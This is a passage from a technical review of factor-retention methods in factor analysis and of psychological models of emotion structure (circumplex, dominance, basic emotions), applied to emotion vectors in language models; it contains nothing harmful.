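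Researchers can also run a separate factor analysis on each half of the sample and keep only as many factors as appear in both halves. They need to compare the loadings, because two analyses can find the same number of factors without finding the same factors. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, give an example that uses a language model instead of a second sample. They factored the similarities in meaning among 50 personality items written to measure five traits. Their retention criteria tied between five and six factors, and they kept five. Only three of these each corresponded mainly to a single trait. The other two mixed most of the extraversion items with some of the agreeableness items.

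Replication across two halves of the data can't reveal a quirk in the wording of the items, because both halves share it. The same problem applies to the emotion stories, which all share Claude's writing habits.

### How the rules do in simulations

Nobody knows the true number of factors in real data, so researchers test the rules on artificial data where they set the number themselves. In the best-known comparison, Zwick and Velicer (1986) built 48 correlation matrices that differed in features such as the number of items, the number of components and the size of the loadings. They drew five samples from each matrix at each of two sample sizes, 480 in all. Parallel analysis and MAP did best overall. The scree test was fairly accurate but variable, Bartlett's likelihood-ratio test was worse, and Kaiser's rule tended to keep far too many components. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban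 and Owen, 2019) reports that when parallel analysis erred, it kept too many components about 65 percent of the time.

Eaton (1991), in *Determining the Number of Principal Components*, also found parallel analysis and MAP extremely accurate. Their accuracy depended most on how strongly the items loaded on their components and how many items each component had. Sample size had a smaller and less consistent effect.

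*A systematic approach to identify and evaluate missing data patterns and mechanisms* (Davey and Dai, 2020) reports a much larger simulation. Davey and Dai varied the number of components (1, 3, 5 or 10), the number of items per component (3, 5 or 10), the number of people (100, 250 or 1,000) and the share of missing answers, which gave 108 conditions with 1,000 data sets each. Each item recorded, as yes or no, whether an answer was missing. Before they converted the scores to yes or no, items on the same component correlated at 0.7 and items on different components at 0.3.

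| Rule | Correct number of components |
|---|---|
| Parallel analysis (95th percentile) | 87.8% |
| Empirical Kaiser criterion | 79.3% |
| Kaiser's rule | 73.3% |
| Profile likelihood (an automatic scree test) | 67.4% |

Accuracy differed greatly between conditions, which the averages don't show. Parallel analysis found the right number of components at least 95 percent of the time in all 36 conditions with 1,000 people, in 31 with 250 people, and in only 14 with 100 people. The automatic scree test reached 95 percent in every condition with one component but in just one condition with ten. Kaiser's rule did fairly well here, and Davey and Dai recommend it for samples of 100 with at least three components and five items for each. Zwick and Velicer's finding that it keeps far too many components doesn't hold for every kind of data.

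These scores depend on what the researchers put into the artificial data. When each data set contains a few strong factors plus noise, a rule that keeps every factor it can distinguish from noise will do well. If real data also contain many weak factors, the same rule may keep more factors than researchers want.

### The edge of the noise

Random matrix theory, the branch of mathematics that studies the eigenvalues of matrices filled with random numbers, can predict the noise eigenvalues without a simulation. Suppose $n$ people answer $p$ unrelated items, each with a variance of 1. Marchenko and Pastur showed in 1967 that when both numbers are large, the eigenvalues spread out between two limits, and the upper one is

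$$\lambda_{+}=\left(1+\sqrt{p/n}\right)^2$$

The limit depends only on the ratio of items to people. It reaches 1, Kaiser's threshold, only when there are vastly more people than items. The simulated averages from Geneva come close to it:

| People | Items | Largest noise eigenvalue, simulated | Marchenko-Pastur edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 5.26 | 5.83 |
| 100 | 20 | 1.90 | 2.09 |
| 100 | 50 | 2.71 | 2.91 |
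| 1,000 | 20 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1.46 | 1.50 |

The simulated values are a little lower because the formula describes very large data sets. Dobriban and Owen use an edge of this kind as the threshold, a method they call deterministic parallel analysis. It gives the same answer every time and ran 10 to 15 times faster than shuffling in their tests.

The theory also shows that some real factors are too weak to detect. If noise has a variance of 1 in every direction, a factor must add enough variance along its own direction to stand out, and Dobriban gives this threshold as $\sqrt{p/n}$. If a factor adds less, its sample eigenvalue falls at the edge of the noise, where it looks like any other large noise eigenvalue.

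With 20 items, the threshold is 0.45 for 100 people and 0.14 for 1,000. A factor that affects four items with loadings of 0.3 adds about 4 × 0.09 = 0.36, so it can be detected with 1,000 people but not with 100. The three components that parallel analysis rejected in the invented example could include a factor like this, because the test shows only that 100 people aren't enough to tell them from chance.

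### Small factors behind large ones

A strong factor can also hide a weaker one that would be detected by itself, which Dobriban and Owen call *shadowing*. Shuffling breaks up a factor's pattern but keeps its variance, which then becomes part of the noise in the comparison data. The stronger the factor, the more it raises the threshold for the others.

Dobriban simulated 500 people and 300 variables with two factors, both strong enough to detect. He kept the weaker factor fixed and strengthened the other. Parallel analysis found both at first, but it consistently found only one once the stronger factor was about six times as strong as the weaker one. Davey and Dai's items were all correlated to some degree, which creates a large first component, so the same effect may partly explain why parallel analysis struggled in their small samples.

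One remedy is to lower the threshold after each factor. In *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*, Braeken and van Assen multiply the Marchenko-Pastur edge by the average variance left after the earlier components, and never let the threshold fall below 1. In the invented example, the first threshold is 2.09. The first component takes 4.60 of the total variance of 20 and leaves 15.40 for the other 19, an average of 0.81, so the second threshold is 1.70. The third eigenvalue, 1.35, is below the third threshold of 1.50, so this rule also keeps two components, though the third misses by less than it does with the original edge.

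Dobriban and Owen instead subtract each factor from the data once they have accepted it and then recompute the edge. This recovered the hidden factors in their simulations but failed badly on real data. They applied four versions of parallel analysis to 9,730 genetic variants in 1,043 people from 51 populations. The ordinary version kept 212 factors and the deterministic version kept 122. The version with subtraction kept 1,042, all the axes in the data, because each subtraction lowered the threshold enough to let in the next factor. A stricter version, which keeps a factor only if its direction can be estimated accurately, kept 4. Plots of the people along the first eight axes showed visible clusters, so Dobriban and Owen consider 4 cautious and the other three counts far too high.

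In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals*, Jha (2026) replaces each value with its rank among the values of the same variable before shuffling, so that extreme values count for less. In simulations with 2,000 people, 400 variables and both strong and weak factors, ordinary parallel analysis never found the right number of factors in any of eight settings. The rank version was right at least 92 percent of the time in six of the settings and never in the other two.

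### Too few, too many, or no true number

Researchers disagree about whether it is worse to keep too few factors or too many. Some think too few is worse because it merges distinct factors that later analysis can't separate. A surplus factor does less harm, they argue, because researchers can recognize it by its few strong loadings and ignore it. Others respond that surplus factors are rarely so easy to recognize. They can split a real factor in two or collect unrelated items, and people can find a name for almost any group of items. Each extra factor also adds loadings to estimate from the same data, which makes all the estimates less precise.

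In the three-factor solution for the values questionnaire, one of the ten social love items loaded at only 0.24 on the social love factor and 0.28 on independence. With a fourth factor, it loaded at 0.58 on the new one, so three factors had described it poorly. But items from the other two scales also loaded on the new factor, so it isn't obvious what it measures. The ten-factor solution gave one item a large negative unique variance, which is impossible and usually a sign that a model has too many factors for its data.

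Preacher and colleagues think it is a mistake to search for the "true" number of factors. The factor model is at best an approximation, since answers rarely depend on factors in a perfectly linear way and loadings differ somewhat between people. Cattell, who invented the scree test, thought the correct number would be larger than the number of items, and others have argued that it is infinite. In either case, no data set could reveal it. Researchers can instead look for the number that best serves a stated purpose.

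Factors can be divided into *major* ones, which affect many items strongly, and *minor* ones, which are real but small. Preacher and colleagues simulated data with both kinds. Major factors supplied 60 percent of each item's variance, and the many minor factors ensured that no small model fitted exactly. The lower end of the RMSEA interval was the most consistent guide to the number of major factors. AIC was the best guide to the number of factors that would best predict a new sample, which grew with sample size. With 100 people, it usually equaled the number of major factors. With 3,000, it was often higher because there was enough data to estimate some of the minor factors too.

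In *Teaching Software Metrology*, Kaiser's rule suggested five factors, the scree plot two to seven, theory six and parallel analysis 21. The very large sample explains much of the gap between 5 and 21, because noise eigenvalues fall towards 1 as samples grow, so even minor factors can exceed them. All 21 factors may have exceeded chance and still been too many for a short description. The paper settles on seven for now.

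Some choices of number are still better than others. In the values questionnaire, the third factor improved prediction far more than the next four together, and an analysis that left it out would describe the data poorly for almost any purpose. Dobriban also notes that the number of large factors is well defined in a large enough data set, even though the loadings aren't. It is harder to decide whether to keep medium-sized factors, where the eigenvalues shrink gradually and the line between major and minor is partly a matter of choice.

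### Rotation

The loadings aren't well defined because the same correlations fit many sets of axes. If $T$ is any rotation, then $TT^{\top}$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, so

$$(\Lambda T)(\Lambda T)^{\top}=\Lambda TT^{\top}\Lambda^{\top}=\Lambda\Lambda^{\top}$$

The rotated loadings reproduce every correlation exactly as well as the original ones.

Suppose item A has loadings of 0.8 and 0 on two factors, and item B has loadings of 0.6 and 0.6. Their correlation is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.48. A looks like a pure measure of the first factor and B like a mixture. After a 45-degree rotation, A has loadings of 0.57 and −0.57 and B has loadings of 0.85 and 0, so B looks pure and A looks mixed, but their correlation is still 0.48. Data from more people wouldn't help to choose between the two descriptions, because both make the same predictions.

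Researchers usually choose the rotation that is easiest to interpret, often one that gives each item a high loading on one factor and loadings near zero on the rest. They can also let the factors correlate, which changes the model to $R=\Lambda\Phi\Lambda^{\top}+\Psi$, where $\Phi$ holds the correlations between factors. Preacher and colleagues used such a rotation for the values questionnaire. These choices assume that simple loading patterns are more likely to be meaningful, which is often reasonable, but researchers can't confirm it from the correlations.

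Principal component analysis doesn't avoid the problem. It always puts the first axis where the variance is greatest, but this is also a convention, and the result depends on which items are in the data. Adding ten more items about fear to a questionnaire can shift the first component towards fear without changing anyone's feelings.

Rotating two axes within their plane changes how much variance each carries but not their total. The first two components of Claude's emotion vectors carry about 27 and 14 percent of the variance. If the axes were rotated by 45 degrees, each would carry about 20.5 percent, and the total would still be 41 percent. A rule that supports keeping two axes therefore supports the plane, but it can't show that valence and arousal are the right axes within it. Psychologists have long disputed that question for human emotion.

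## Valence, arousal and the circular order of emotions

The axes that researchers now look for in language models were first found in studies of words in general. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on dozens of scales between opposites, such as warm–cold, soft–hard and ugly–beautiful. Ratings on different scales were strongly correlated, and three factors summarised most of them: *evaluation* (good or bad), *potency* (strong or weak) and *activity* (active or passive). Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) report in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* that the same three factors appeared in many countries.

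In the 1970s Mehrabian and Russell applied the three factors to feelings and renamed them pleasure, arousal and dominance. Pleasure is another name for valence, and dominance is the feeling of being in control. In their 1977 study, people rated emotion terms on all three, and these are the ratings used to check Claude's axes. In 1980 Russell dropped dominance and argued that two axes were enough.

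### Russell's circle of 28 words

*A Circumplex Model of Affect* (Russell, 1980) proposed that emotions lie around a circle, with pleasure at 0 degrees, excitement at 45, arousal at 90, distress at 135, displeasure at 180, depression at 225, sleepiness at 270 and relaxation at 315. At the time, most psychologists who analysed mood questionnaires reported six to twelve independent factors, such as sadness, anxiety, anger and elation. If sadness and elation were independent, knowing that someone is elated would not help predict whether they are also sad. Russell thought that the format of the rating scales had hidden the fact that such emotions are opposites.

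Russell tested the idea on 28 words. In one study, 36 students placed eight category words around the edge of a circle, with opposite feelings across from each other and similar ones close together. Ten of them produced exactly the predicted order, and the median correlation between a student's arrangement and the prediction was 0.80. The students also sorted the 28 words into the eight categories, and he averaged the directions of the chosen categories to get an angle for each word. Happy was at 7.8 degrees, excited at 48.6, miserable at 188.7 and sleepy at 271.9.

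This procedure partly produces the circular arrangement. If half the students put a word under pleasure and half under excitement, the word is placed at 22.5 degrees and 92 percent of the radius. A word can fall well inside the circle only if students disagree widely about where it belongs. The 28 words fell between 71 and 97 percent of the radius.

Russell therefore also used multidimensional scaling, which doesn't assume a circle. Another 34 students, none of whom had taken a psychology course, sorted the words into groups several times. Words that often shared a group counted as similar, and a program arranged all 28 so that similar words lay close together. The misfit fell from 0.288 with one dimension to 0.073 with two, but only to 0.053 with three. The two-dimensional map again formed a rough circle. Russell made a third map from separate ratings of pleasure and arousal, and each map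 accounted for 94 or 95 percent of the variance in either of the others.

Sorting words shows what people take the words to mean, which may differ from how they feel. So Russell also used data from 343 students who had rated how accurately 518 adjectives described their feelings that day. He analysed 28 of these adjectives, replacing two of the original words with near-synonyms. The first two components explained 45.8 percent of the variance. Three more explained another 13.1 percent and had eigenvalues above 1, so Kaiser's rule would have kept all five. Russell kept two, which is where the scree plot had its elbow.

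Russell also examined the five-component solution. After rotation, its components were happy–sad, tense–relaxed, sleepy, angry and alarmed. "Angry" and "annoyed" belonged to one component, and "afraid", "alarmed" and "astonished" to another. Russell then ran a principal component analysis on scores for the five components and found that two dimensions explained 70.3 percent of their variance. He took this as evidence that the five were not independent. That inference is fair, but reducing them to two dimensions also removed the separation between anger and fear.

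Russell's 46 percent is close to Claude's 41 percent, but measurement error limits Russell's figure far more. Russell estimated the reliability of a one-item scale at 0.51 for pleasure and 0.32 for arousal, so half or more of the variance in one answer may be error. Two components that explain 46 percent could therefore capture most of the variance that any set of dimensions could explain. Noise does not limit emotion vectors to the same extent, because it probably makes up only 2 or 3 percent of the variance in Gemma's.

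### What a circumplex requires

Louis Guttman introduced the term *circumplex* in 1954 for variables that fall in a circular order. In a strict version, each emotion word $i$ has an angle $\theta_i$, and a person's rating of the word is

$$x_i = r\,(V\cos\theta_i + A\sin\theta_i) + u_i$$

Here $V$ and $A$ are the person's valence and arousal, which are uncorrelated and have a variance of one. The radius $r$ is the same for every word, and $u_i$ is whatever affects only that word. If every rating also has a variance of one, the correlation between two words is

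$$\rho_{ij} = r^2\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j)$$

The correlation between two words depends only on the angle between them. With $r^2 = 0.42$ and Russell's angles, happy should correlate at 0.32 with excited, −0.04 with sleepy and −0.42 with miserable.

Rotating the axes leaves these correlations unchanged, as in any factor model. When words lie evenly around a circle, all rotations also give equally simple loadings, so a circumplex has no privileged axes. Russell therefore regarded the choice of rotation as arbitrary, though he found pleasure and arousal a convenient pair.

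A circumplex requires emotion words to lie around a circle in the plane of valence and arousal, which is a stronger claim than that these are the two leading axes. The share of variance that two axes explain does not show whether the words form a circle. Two axes could explain nearly all the variance even if the words clustered at the four ends of the axes, forming a cross, or filled the plane evenly out to some edge. Conversely, if 28 words lay evenly around a perfect circle with $r^2 = 0.42$, two components would explain only about 46 percent of the variance, the same as in Russell's data.

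If emotion words are evenly spaced on a circle, PC1 and PC2 have equal eigenvalues, and the variance outside their plane is unique to single words and spread thinly over the other components. In Gemma, PC1 carries about twice as much variance as PC2. Words clustered near the two ends of the valence axis could explain that gap and still lie on a circle. PC3 is harder to explain because it carries 11.6 percent of the variance, more than thirty times the roughly 0.36 percent that each of the 168 components after PC2 would carry if the variance outside the plane were unique to single words. The emotions may still form a ring when projected onto two axes, but a circumplex can't fully describe how Gemma's vectors relate to each other.

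### The 45-degree rotation and core affect

Some of the best-known disputes among psychologists leave the two-dimensional plane untouched. David Watson and Auke Tellegen (1985) turned Russell's axes by 45 degrees so that they ran through the densest groups of words, as the textbook chapter *Dimensional Models* describes. They called the new axes positive affect and negative affect. In terms of valence and arousal,

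$$PA = \frac{V+A}{\sqrt2},\qquad NA = \frac{A-V}{\sqrt2}$$

Excitement, halfway between pleasure and arousal, lies on the positive affect axis and scores zero on negative affect, while distress lies on the negative affect axis and scores zero on positive affect. The names are confusing because the opposite of high positive affect is a sluggish feeling, such as depression or boredom, rather than a bad one, and the opposite of high negative affect is calm.

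The two pairs of axes differ only by a rotation, so choosing between them requires evidence other than the correlations. For example, if a drug or a brain system changed excitement without affecting distress, positive and negative affect would be the more useful axes. Clusters of words near the rotated axes are weaker evidence, because they depend on which words the researchers included.

Researchers also disagreed about whether pleasant and unpleasant feelings were two ends of a single dimension or were separable and could occur together. Rafaeli and Revelle describe how researchers from both camps came to suggest the same compromise, a plane with two perpendicular axes and items spread evenly around a circle. Each side could find its own dimensions in this circle, which contains both valence, with its opposite ends, and the two independent axes of Watson and Tellegen.

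Arousal may count for less than valence, even with agreement on the plane. Feldman argued that arousal has less weight in mood reports, and noted that researchers had instead stressed how similar the circles from mood reports and word similarities looked. Less weight on arousal would flatten the circle into an ellipse that is longer along valence. The two-to-one ratio of variance between PC1 and PC2 in Gemma and Claude fits such an ellipse, with about 1.4 times as much spread along valence as along the other axis.

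How many dimensions emotions have also depends on what counts as part of an emotion. Barrett and Russell (1999) write in *The Structure of Current Affect* that "the number of dimensions required to describe affect is two", citing self-reports, word meanings in many cultures and ratings of facial expressions. *Affect* is narrower here than *emotion*. In Russell's later work, the two axes describe *core affect*, how pleasant and how activated a person feels at a given moment. An emotion also includes other things, such as what the person thinks caused the feeling and what they call it. For example, someone who feels pleasant and highly activated and attributes this to an unexpected gift may call the feeling surprise or excitement.

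According to the theory of core affect, two people can have the same core affect while one is angry and the other afraid, so the two axes don't have to distinguish anger from fear. The theory also doesn't predict that emotion vectors in a language model will be two-dimensional. The vectors for Claude and Gemma are averages taken over whole stories, which include the events that caused the emotion, what the character did about it and how other people reacted. It is consistent with the theory that two axes explain 41 percent of the variance among these vectors. This result counts only against the claim that valence and arousal are enough to describe emotion concepts.

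### Anger, fear and dominance

Russell's circle places "angry" and "afraid" side by side. In the 1977 study the two emotions also had very similar ratings for pleasure and arousal, on scales from −1 to 1, but not for dominance:

| | Pleasure | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | −0.51 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Fearful | −0.64 | 0.60 | −0.43 |

Anger and fear are only 0.13 apart on valence and arousal, but adding dominance increases the distance to 0.69. This fits everyday experience, in which angry people tend to feel that they can do something about a situation and frightened people tend to feel that they can't.

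Dominance explained little of the variance in the 1977 data once pleasure and arousal were accounted for, which was one of Russell's reasons for leaving it out. But we would expect a dimension that mainly separates a few pairs of emotions to explain little variance. If most high-dominance words are also pleasant, pleasure already accounts for much of their dominance, and what remains is concentrated in exceptions such as anger.

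Russell's other reason was that dominance isn't part of the feeling. He thought it described people's beliefs about an emotion's causes or consequences. For example, fear involves a threat that seems hard to control, and on his account the lack of control belongs to the threat. This distinction is reasonable for a theory of feelings but less convincing for emotion words, since someone who didn't know that fear involves a threat would not understand the word.

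To study these wider meanings, Fontaine and colleagues (2007), in *The World of Emotions is not Two-Dimensional*, described emotion words by how well 144 features applied to them. The features covered six components of emotion: judgments about the event, changes in the body, expressions of the face and voice, urges to act, the feeling itself and attempts to control it. In all three languages they studied, they needed four dimensions to represent the words. In order of importance, these were pleasantness, potency or control, arousal, and unpredictability. Fontaine and Scherer, in *The global meaning structure of the emotion domain*, later found valence, power, arousal and novelty, again in that order.

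In both studies control comes before arousal, whereas Russell left control out. The choice of features explains at least part of the difference. A study that asks whether a word implies a sense of control or an urge to act is more likely to find a control dimension. Russell could object that Fontaine and colleagues measured the circumstances and consequences of emotions as well as the emotions themselves, and they could reply that these are part of what the words mean. This disagreement is about which features belong in the analysis, so more data wouldn't settle it.

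Valence and arousal recur across very different study designs, but a larger recent study suggests that the dimensions beyond them depend on the rating scales used. Han and Adolphs analyzed the ratings of texts, videos and everyday experiences discussed earlier. Using the 18 scales common to all three, they found a matching pair of factors in each. With more scales, the texts and videos also produced a third factor, which they called *generalizability* and which was distinct from dominance. It came mainly from scales that earlier studies hadn't included. For the videos, six standard tests of how many factors to keep gave answers of one, four or six.

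### A circle fitted to language models

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim that language models contain a circumplex, in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. They started with 211,225 labelled samples from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral, and kept those with exactly one emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the activations at the last token of every comment and subtracted the average for neutral comments. They then subtracted the mean over the 27 results, which cancels the neutral average and leaves emotion vectors in the sense used here.

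PC1 alone matched valence well in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, with a correlation of up to 0.89. No single component matched arousal better than 0.54. Sun and colleagues therefore built the axes from several components at once. They asked the model to rate the valence and arousal of each of the 27 emotion labels from −1 to 1 and used ridge regression to predict those ratings from the vectors:

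$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta\; \lVert Z\beta - y\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

In this formula, $Z$ contains the position of each emotion vector on the leading components, $y$ contains the 27 ratings, and $\beta$ contains the weight of each component. The last term discourages large weights. The valence weights define one direction in the activations, and the arousal weights define another. Sun and colleagues scaled both directions to length one and made them perpendicular.

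Positions along the fitted axes correlated with the model's ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. In a plot of the emotion vectors on these axes, joy and gratitude lie opposite sadness and grief, and the emotions appear to form a ring. Sun and colleagues measured what they call *circularity* by fitting a circle to the 27 points and dividing the points' mean distance from its centre by the standard deviation of those distances. A perfect circle would have an infinite score because all the distances would be equal. They repeated the analysis on two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

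Sun and colleagues don't give a null model to compare the scores with. Points spread evenly over a disc, which isn't a ring, would score 2.83, because their distances from the centre have a mean of two thirds of the radius and a standard deviation of 0.236 of the radius. As a second comparison, the 27 pairs of ratings from Llama that Sun and colleagues list score about 3.8 when measured from their own mean, without any use of activations.

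| Points | Circularity |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 5 | 4.08 |
| Llama's ratings of the 27 labels | about 3.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 6 | 3.13 |
| Evenly filled disc | 2.83 |
| Qwen3 14B, layer 24 | 2.76 |

Qwen3 14B scores slightly below a filled disc, and Qwen3 8B slightly above. Llama's 4.08 is about the score of an evenly filled disc with a central hole a little over a third as wide as the disc. The comparison favours the models, because their scores use a centre chosen to fit the points. These scores therefore don't establish a circle. A disc is still consistent with Russell's model, since he wrote that a disc or a wheel would be a better image than a ring because mild feelings belong near the middle.

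The 3.8 for Llama's ratings shows a further weakness of the measure, which is that ratings can score well without forming a circle. None of the 27 labels has a valence between −0.30 and 0.50, and only sadness and disappointment have arousal below zero. The points form two columns, one pleasant and one unpleasant, mostly in the upper half of the plane. They score well because nearly all of them are about equally far to the left or right of the centre, and circularity measures only how equal the distances from the centre are, not whether the points go all the way round it.

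Supervision could explain much of the resemblance between the vectors and the ratings. The regression finds axes on which the vectors reproduce the ratings, so a plot on those axes will look like the ratings, perhaps stretched in one direction. With only 27 emotions to fit, the regression is also very flexible. Without the penalty, 26 components would be enough to reproduce any 27 ratings exactly, even random ones. Sun and colleagues argue that the method doesn't guarantee a circle, because the ratings are of single words while the vectors come from comments. That is true, but the regression still selected the axes on which the two agree.

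Shuffling the ratings among the emotions and fitting the axes again would show how much of the agreement and the circularity comes from this freedom. Another good test would be to fit the axes on 26 emotions and then place the 27th. The closest test that Sun and colleagues report is on new words. They projected 44,728 English words onto Llama's axes and compared the positions with human ratings. The correlation reached 0.71 for valence but 0.23 for arousal, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the arousal ratings.

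The arousal axis also changes with the ratings used to fit it. Sun and colleagues refitted both axes using human ratings of the 27 labels. The cosine between the old and new directions was above 0.90 in every layer for valence, but the lower bound for arousal was only 0.65, which allows an angle of up to 49 degrees. Steering along the original axes changed the tone of the models' text in the expected directions. This supports the names of the axes but doesn't show that the emotions form a circle, because steering could have the same effect if they filled a disc or formed two columns.

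Scaling the vectors to a common length may have made the layout rounder. The fitted circles have radii of 0.37, 0.37 and 0.39 in the three models. Activations usually differ in scale between models, so such similar radii suggest that Sun and colleagues scaled every emotion vector to a length of one before plotting it, although they don't list this step. If they did scale the vectors, differences in length couldn't have put some emotions farther from the center than others. But scaling alone couldn't have produced a ring. For vectors of length one, a radius of 0.37 means that only about 14 percent of a typical vector's squared length lies in the plane, and scaling doesn't make that share equal across emotions.

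Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, offer similar evidence from another method. They described thousands of English and Chinese words linked to 26 emotions using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, each meant to have a single meaning. They then compressed the features to three dimensions, using the emotion labels as a guide. All three dimensions correlated with both valence and arousal, which confirms that the features carry information about both. But the researchers chose the number three in advance, and the labels helped to shape the space, so the result is not evidence that two or three dimensions are enough.

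### A V shape

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* uses the same Reddit comments but finds that the emotions form a different shape. Choi and Weber asked models to name the emotion in each comment and kept the activations from correct answers. For every pair of emotions, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart and used its accuracy on new comments as the distance between them. They then used multidimensional scaling to turn these distances into a map. Unlike the regression of Sun and colleagues, the scaling did not use valence or arousal ratings.

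In both Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, the map looks like a V, with neutral comments at the bottom, pleasant emotions up one arm and unpleasant emotions up the other. Choi and Weber found the same layout in the much larger Llama 3 70B. They also found that emotions of similar valence grouped together when they used cosine distances between averages instead of classifier accuracy.

Some psychologists prefer a V or a parabola to Russell's circle because strong feelings, whether pleasant or unpleasant, tend to be more activated than weak ones. In a V, arousal depends largely on the strength of valence, whereas in a circle the two are unrelated. The circle also requires some feelings to be strongly pleasant but calm, such as serenity, and others to be strongly unpleasant but inactive, such as depression. It puts the neutral state at the centre, with as wide a range of arousal below it as above.

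The difference in shape comes partly from the choice of words. On Russell's circle, 16 of the 28 words fall below the middle of the arousal axis, among them bored, droopy, tired, sleepy, calm and relaxed. By Llama's own ratings, only 2 of the 27 GoEmotions labels do. A circle can hardly appear when its lower half is almost empty, so a researcher who used Russell's words might find one in the same model. The V may therefore reflect the emotions that people express in Reddit comments, where few people mention low-arousal states such as feeling droopy.

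Choi and Weber compared the maps with average human ratings of valence and arousal for 17 emotion categories, taken from a standard list of English words. They rotated and resized each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, measured the fit, and repeated the process 2,000 times with the emotion names shuffled. The real fit was better than chance in 36 of 42 layers in Gemma, 17 of 32 in Mistral and 34 of 80 in Llama. Unlike the circularity scores, this test accounts for how well a map can be made to fit by chance. But a map that placed emotions correctly by valence and at random by arousal could also beat the shuffled versions, so the test doesn't isolate arousal.

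If the V is right, valence and arousal are less separate than a flat plot suggests. Emotions would lie along a single bent line that runs from the tip of one arm down through neutral and up the other, and an emotion's position on that line would give both its valence and its arousal. Choi and Weber checked this with Isomap, which measures distances along a curved surface rather than straight through it. Isomap preserved each emotion's neighbours clearly better than ordinary scaling did in one dimension, but the methods performed almost equally well in two or more. They got a similar one-dimensional order by applying Isomap to the human ratings. However, the bend accounts for only a little of the overall structure, and when they tested the eigenvalues, they found variance spread over many dimensions.

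### Looking for dominance in models

Dominance might be easier to find in language models than in Russell's mood reports if a model's emotion vectors reflect everything that goes with an emotion in text, including who controls the situation. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) believe they found it in Llama 3.1 8B. They used neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions, and computed components from the activations for individual sentences rather than from each emotion's average. They interpret PC1 as valence, PC2 as dominance, PC3 as the urge to approach or avoid something and PC4 as arousal.

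The order of the emotions along these components is stable across layers, with average rank correlations between layers of 0.87 for PC1, 0.83 for PC2 and 0.80 for PC3. The components' names are much less certain. Reichman and colleagues chose them by looking at which emotions fell at each end of a component. Their main data cover only nine categories, including neutral, so it is easy to find a plausible name for almost any order.

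Reichman and colleagues interpret PC2 as dominance because fear and sadness are at one end and happiness and surprise at the other. But PC1 also separates happiness and surprise from fear, and surprise isn't an obvious example of being in control. Anger would be a better test because it is unpleasant like fear but higher in dominance. If PC2 is dominance, anger should be well away from fear on it. Anger and fear are at the same end of PC3, which Reichman and colleagues interpret as avoidance, although many psychologists class anger as an approach emotion because angry people often move towards whatever angered them.

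Kozlowski and colleagues looked directly for Osgood's three factors in the embedding tables of language models. For each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, they took the difference between the two embeddings in each of ten pairs of opposites and averaged these differences to get a direction. They then measured 301 words along all 28 directions and compared the results with a survey in which about 24 people had rated each word on each scale.

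Three components explained between 40 and 55 percent of the variance in the models, compared with about 11 percent if the 28 scales were unrelated. The correlations between scales in Gemma 3 12B resembled those in the survey, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two sets. In the survey, the components matched evaluation, potency and activity. In the Gemma models, the first was clearly evaluation and the third was roughly activity, but the second ran from plain and bland to colourful and spicy. Kozlowski and colleagues call this second component "vibrancy" and accept that it isn't potency.

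The two studies that come closest to finding a dominance axis disagree. They also used different material. Most of Kozlowski and colleagues' words are not about emotion, and an embedding table can't reflect context. The larger sets of emotion vectors allow a more direct check. The 1977 study rated dominance as well as pleasure and arousal, and 45 of its words are also in the list of 171. Those words could show whether PC3, or some mixture of the smaller components, follows dominance and separates anger from fear.

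## Basic emotions and accounts with many categories

A dominance axis can separate anger from fear, but only as two positions on the same scales. Basic-emotion theorists think that anger and fear are different kinds of state, roughly as measles and flu are different diseases, and that any scales they share are secondary. Other researchers find dozens of emotions that can be distinguished but blend into one another. Counting dimensions can't show which of these views is right, for people or for language models.

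### The basic-emotion claim

Paul Ekman, Carroll Izard and Jaak Panksepp developed the best-known versions of the theory. They disagreed on details, but the shared argument goes roughly like this:

1. There are only a few basic emotions. Ekman's classic list has happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. Izard's list was longer and included interest and shame. Panksepp proposed seven emotional systems in the mammalian brain, among them rage, fear, care and play.
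2. Each emotion has typical causes, such as a threat for fear and an obstacle for anger.
3. Each emotion brings its own package of responses, including a facial expression, changes in the body and an urge to act.
4. A mechanism specific to that emotion produces the package, and we inherit the mechanism rather than learn it.
5. The categories therefore exist whether or not anyone has words for them. Philosophers call such categories *natural kinds*.

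Most of the evidence for basic emotions comes from studies of facial expressions and animal behaviour. In the late 1960s Ekman and Wallace Friesen asked Fore villagers in New Guinea, who had little contact with outsiders, to match photographs of faces to short stories. The villagers usually chose the expected face, though they often failed to tell fear from surprise. Panksepp drew on experiments in which electrical stimulation deep in an animal's brain triggered behaviour such as attack or flight. *The Discrete Emotions Questionnaire* cites both kinds of evidence and notes that the usual self-report questionnaires measure only broad positive and negative affect. These questionnaires therefore could not detect basic emotions even if they existed.

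The five steps can fail separately. Rats may well have an inherited circuit for attack, but the English word "anger" could still cover many states that don't involve it. Izard and Ekman both later gave learning a larger role in everyday emotions, which makes the theory more plausible but harder to test.

### Tests on the body and behaviour

In the largest test, Lench, Flores and Bench (2011) combined 687 studies in which researchers had induced happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety. They concluded that each emotion organises thought, judgment, experience, behaviour and physiology, and that valence and arousal don't explain the pattern.

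Lindquist, Siegel and colleagues (2013) disputed both conclusions in *The Hundred-Year Emotion War*. In their view, a basic emotion has to produce responses that are *consistent*, meaning that they occur in every instance of the emotion, and *specific*, meaning that they occur in no other emotion. Lench and colleagues had counted any difference between two emotions, in whatever direction, so they could not show either. The sizes of the differences also follow valence and arousal closely:

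| Emotions compared | Main difference on the two axes | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|
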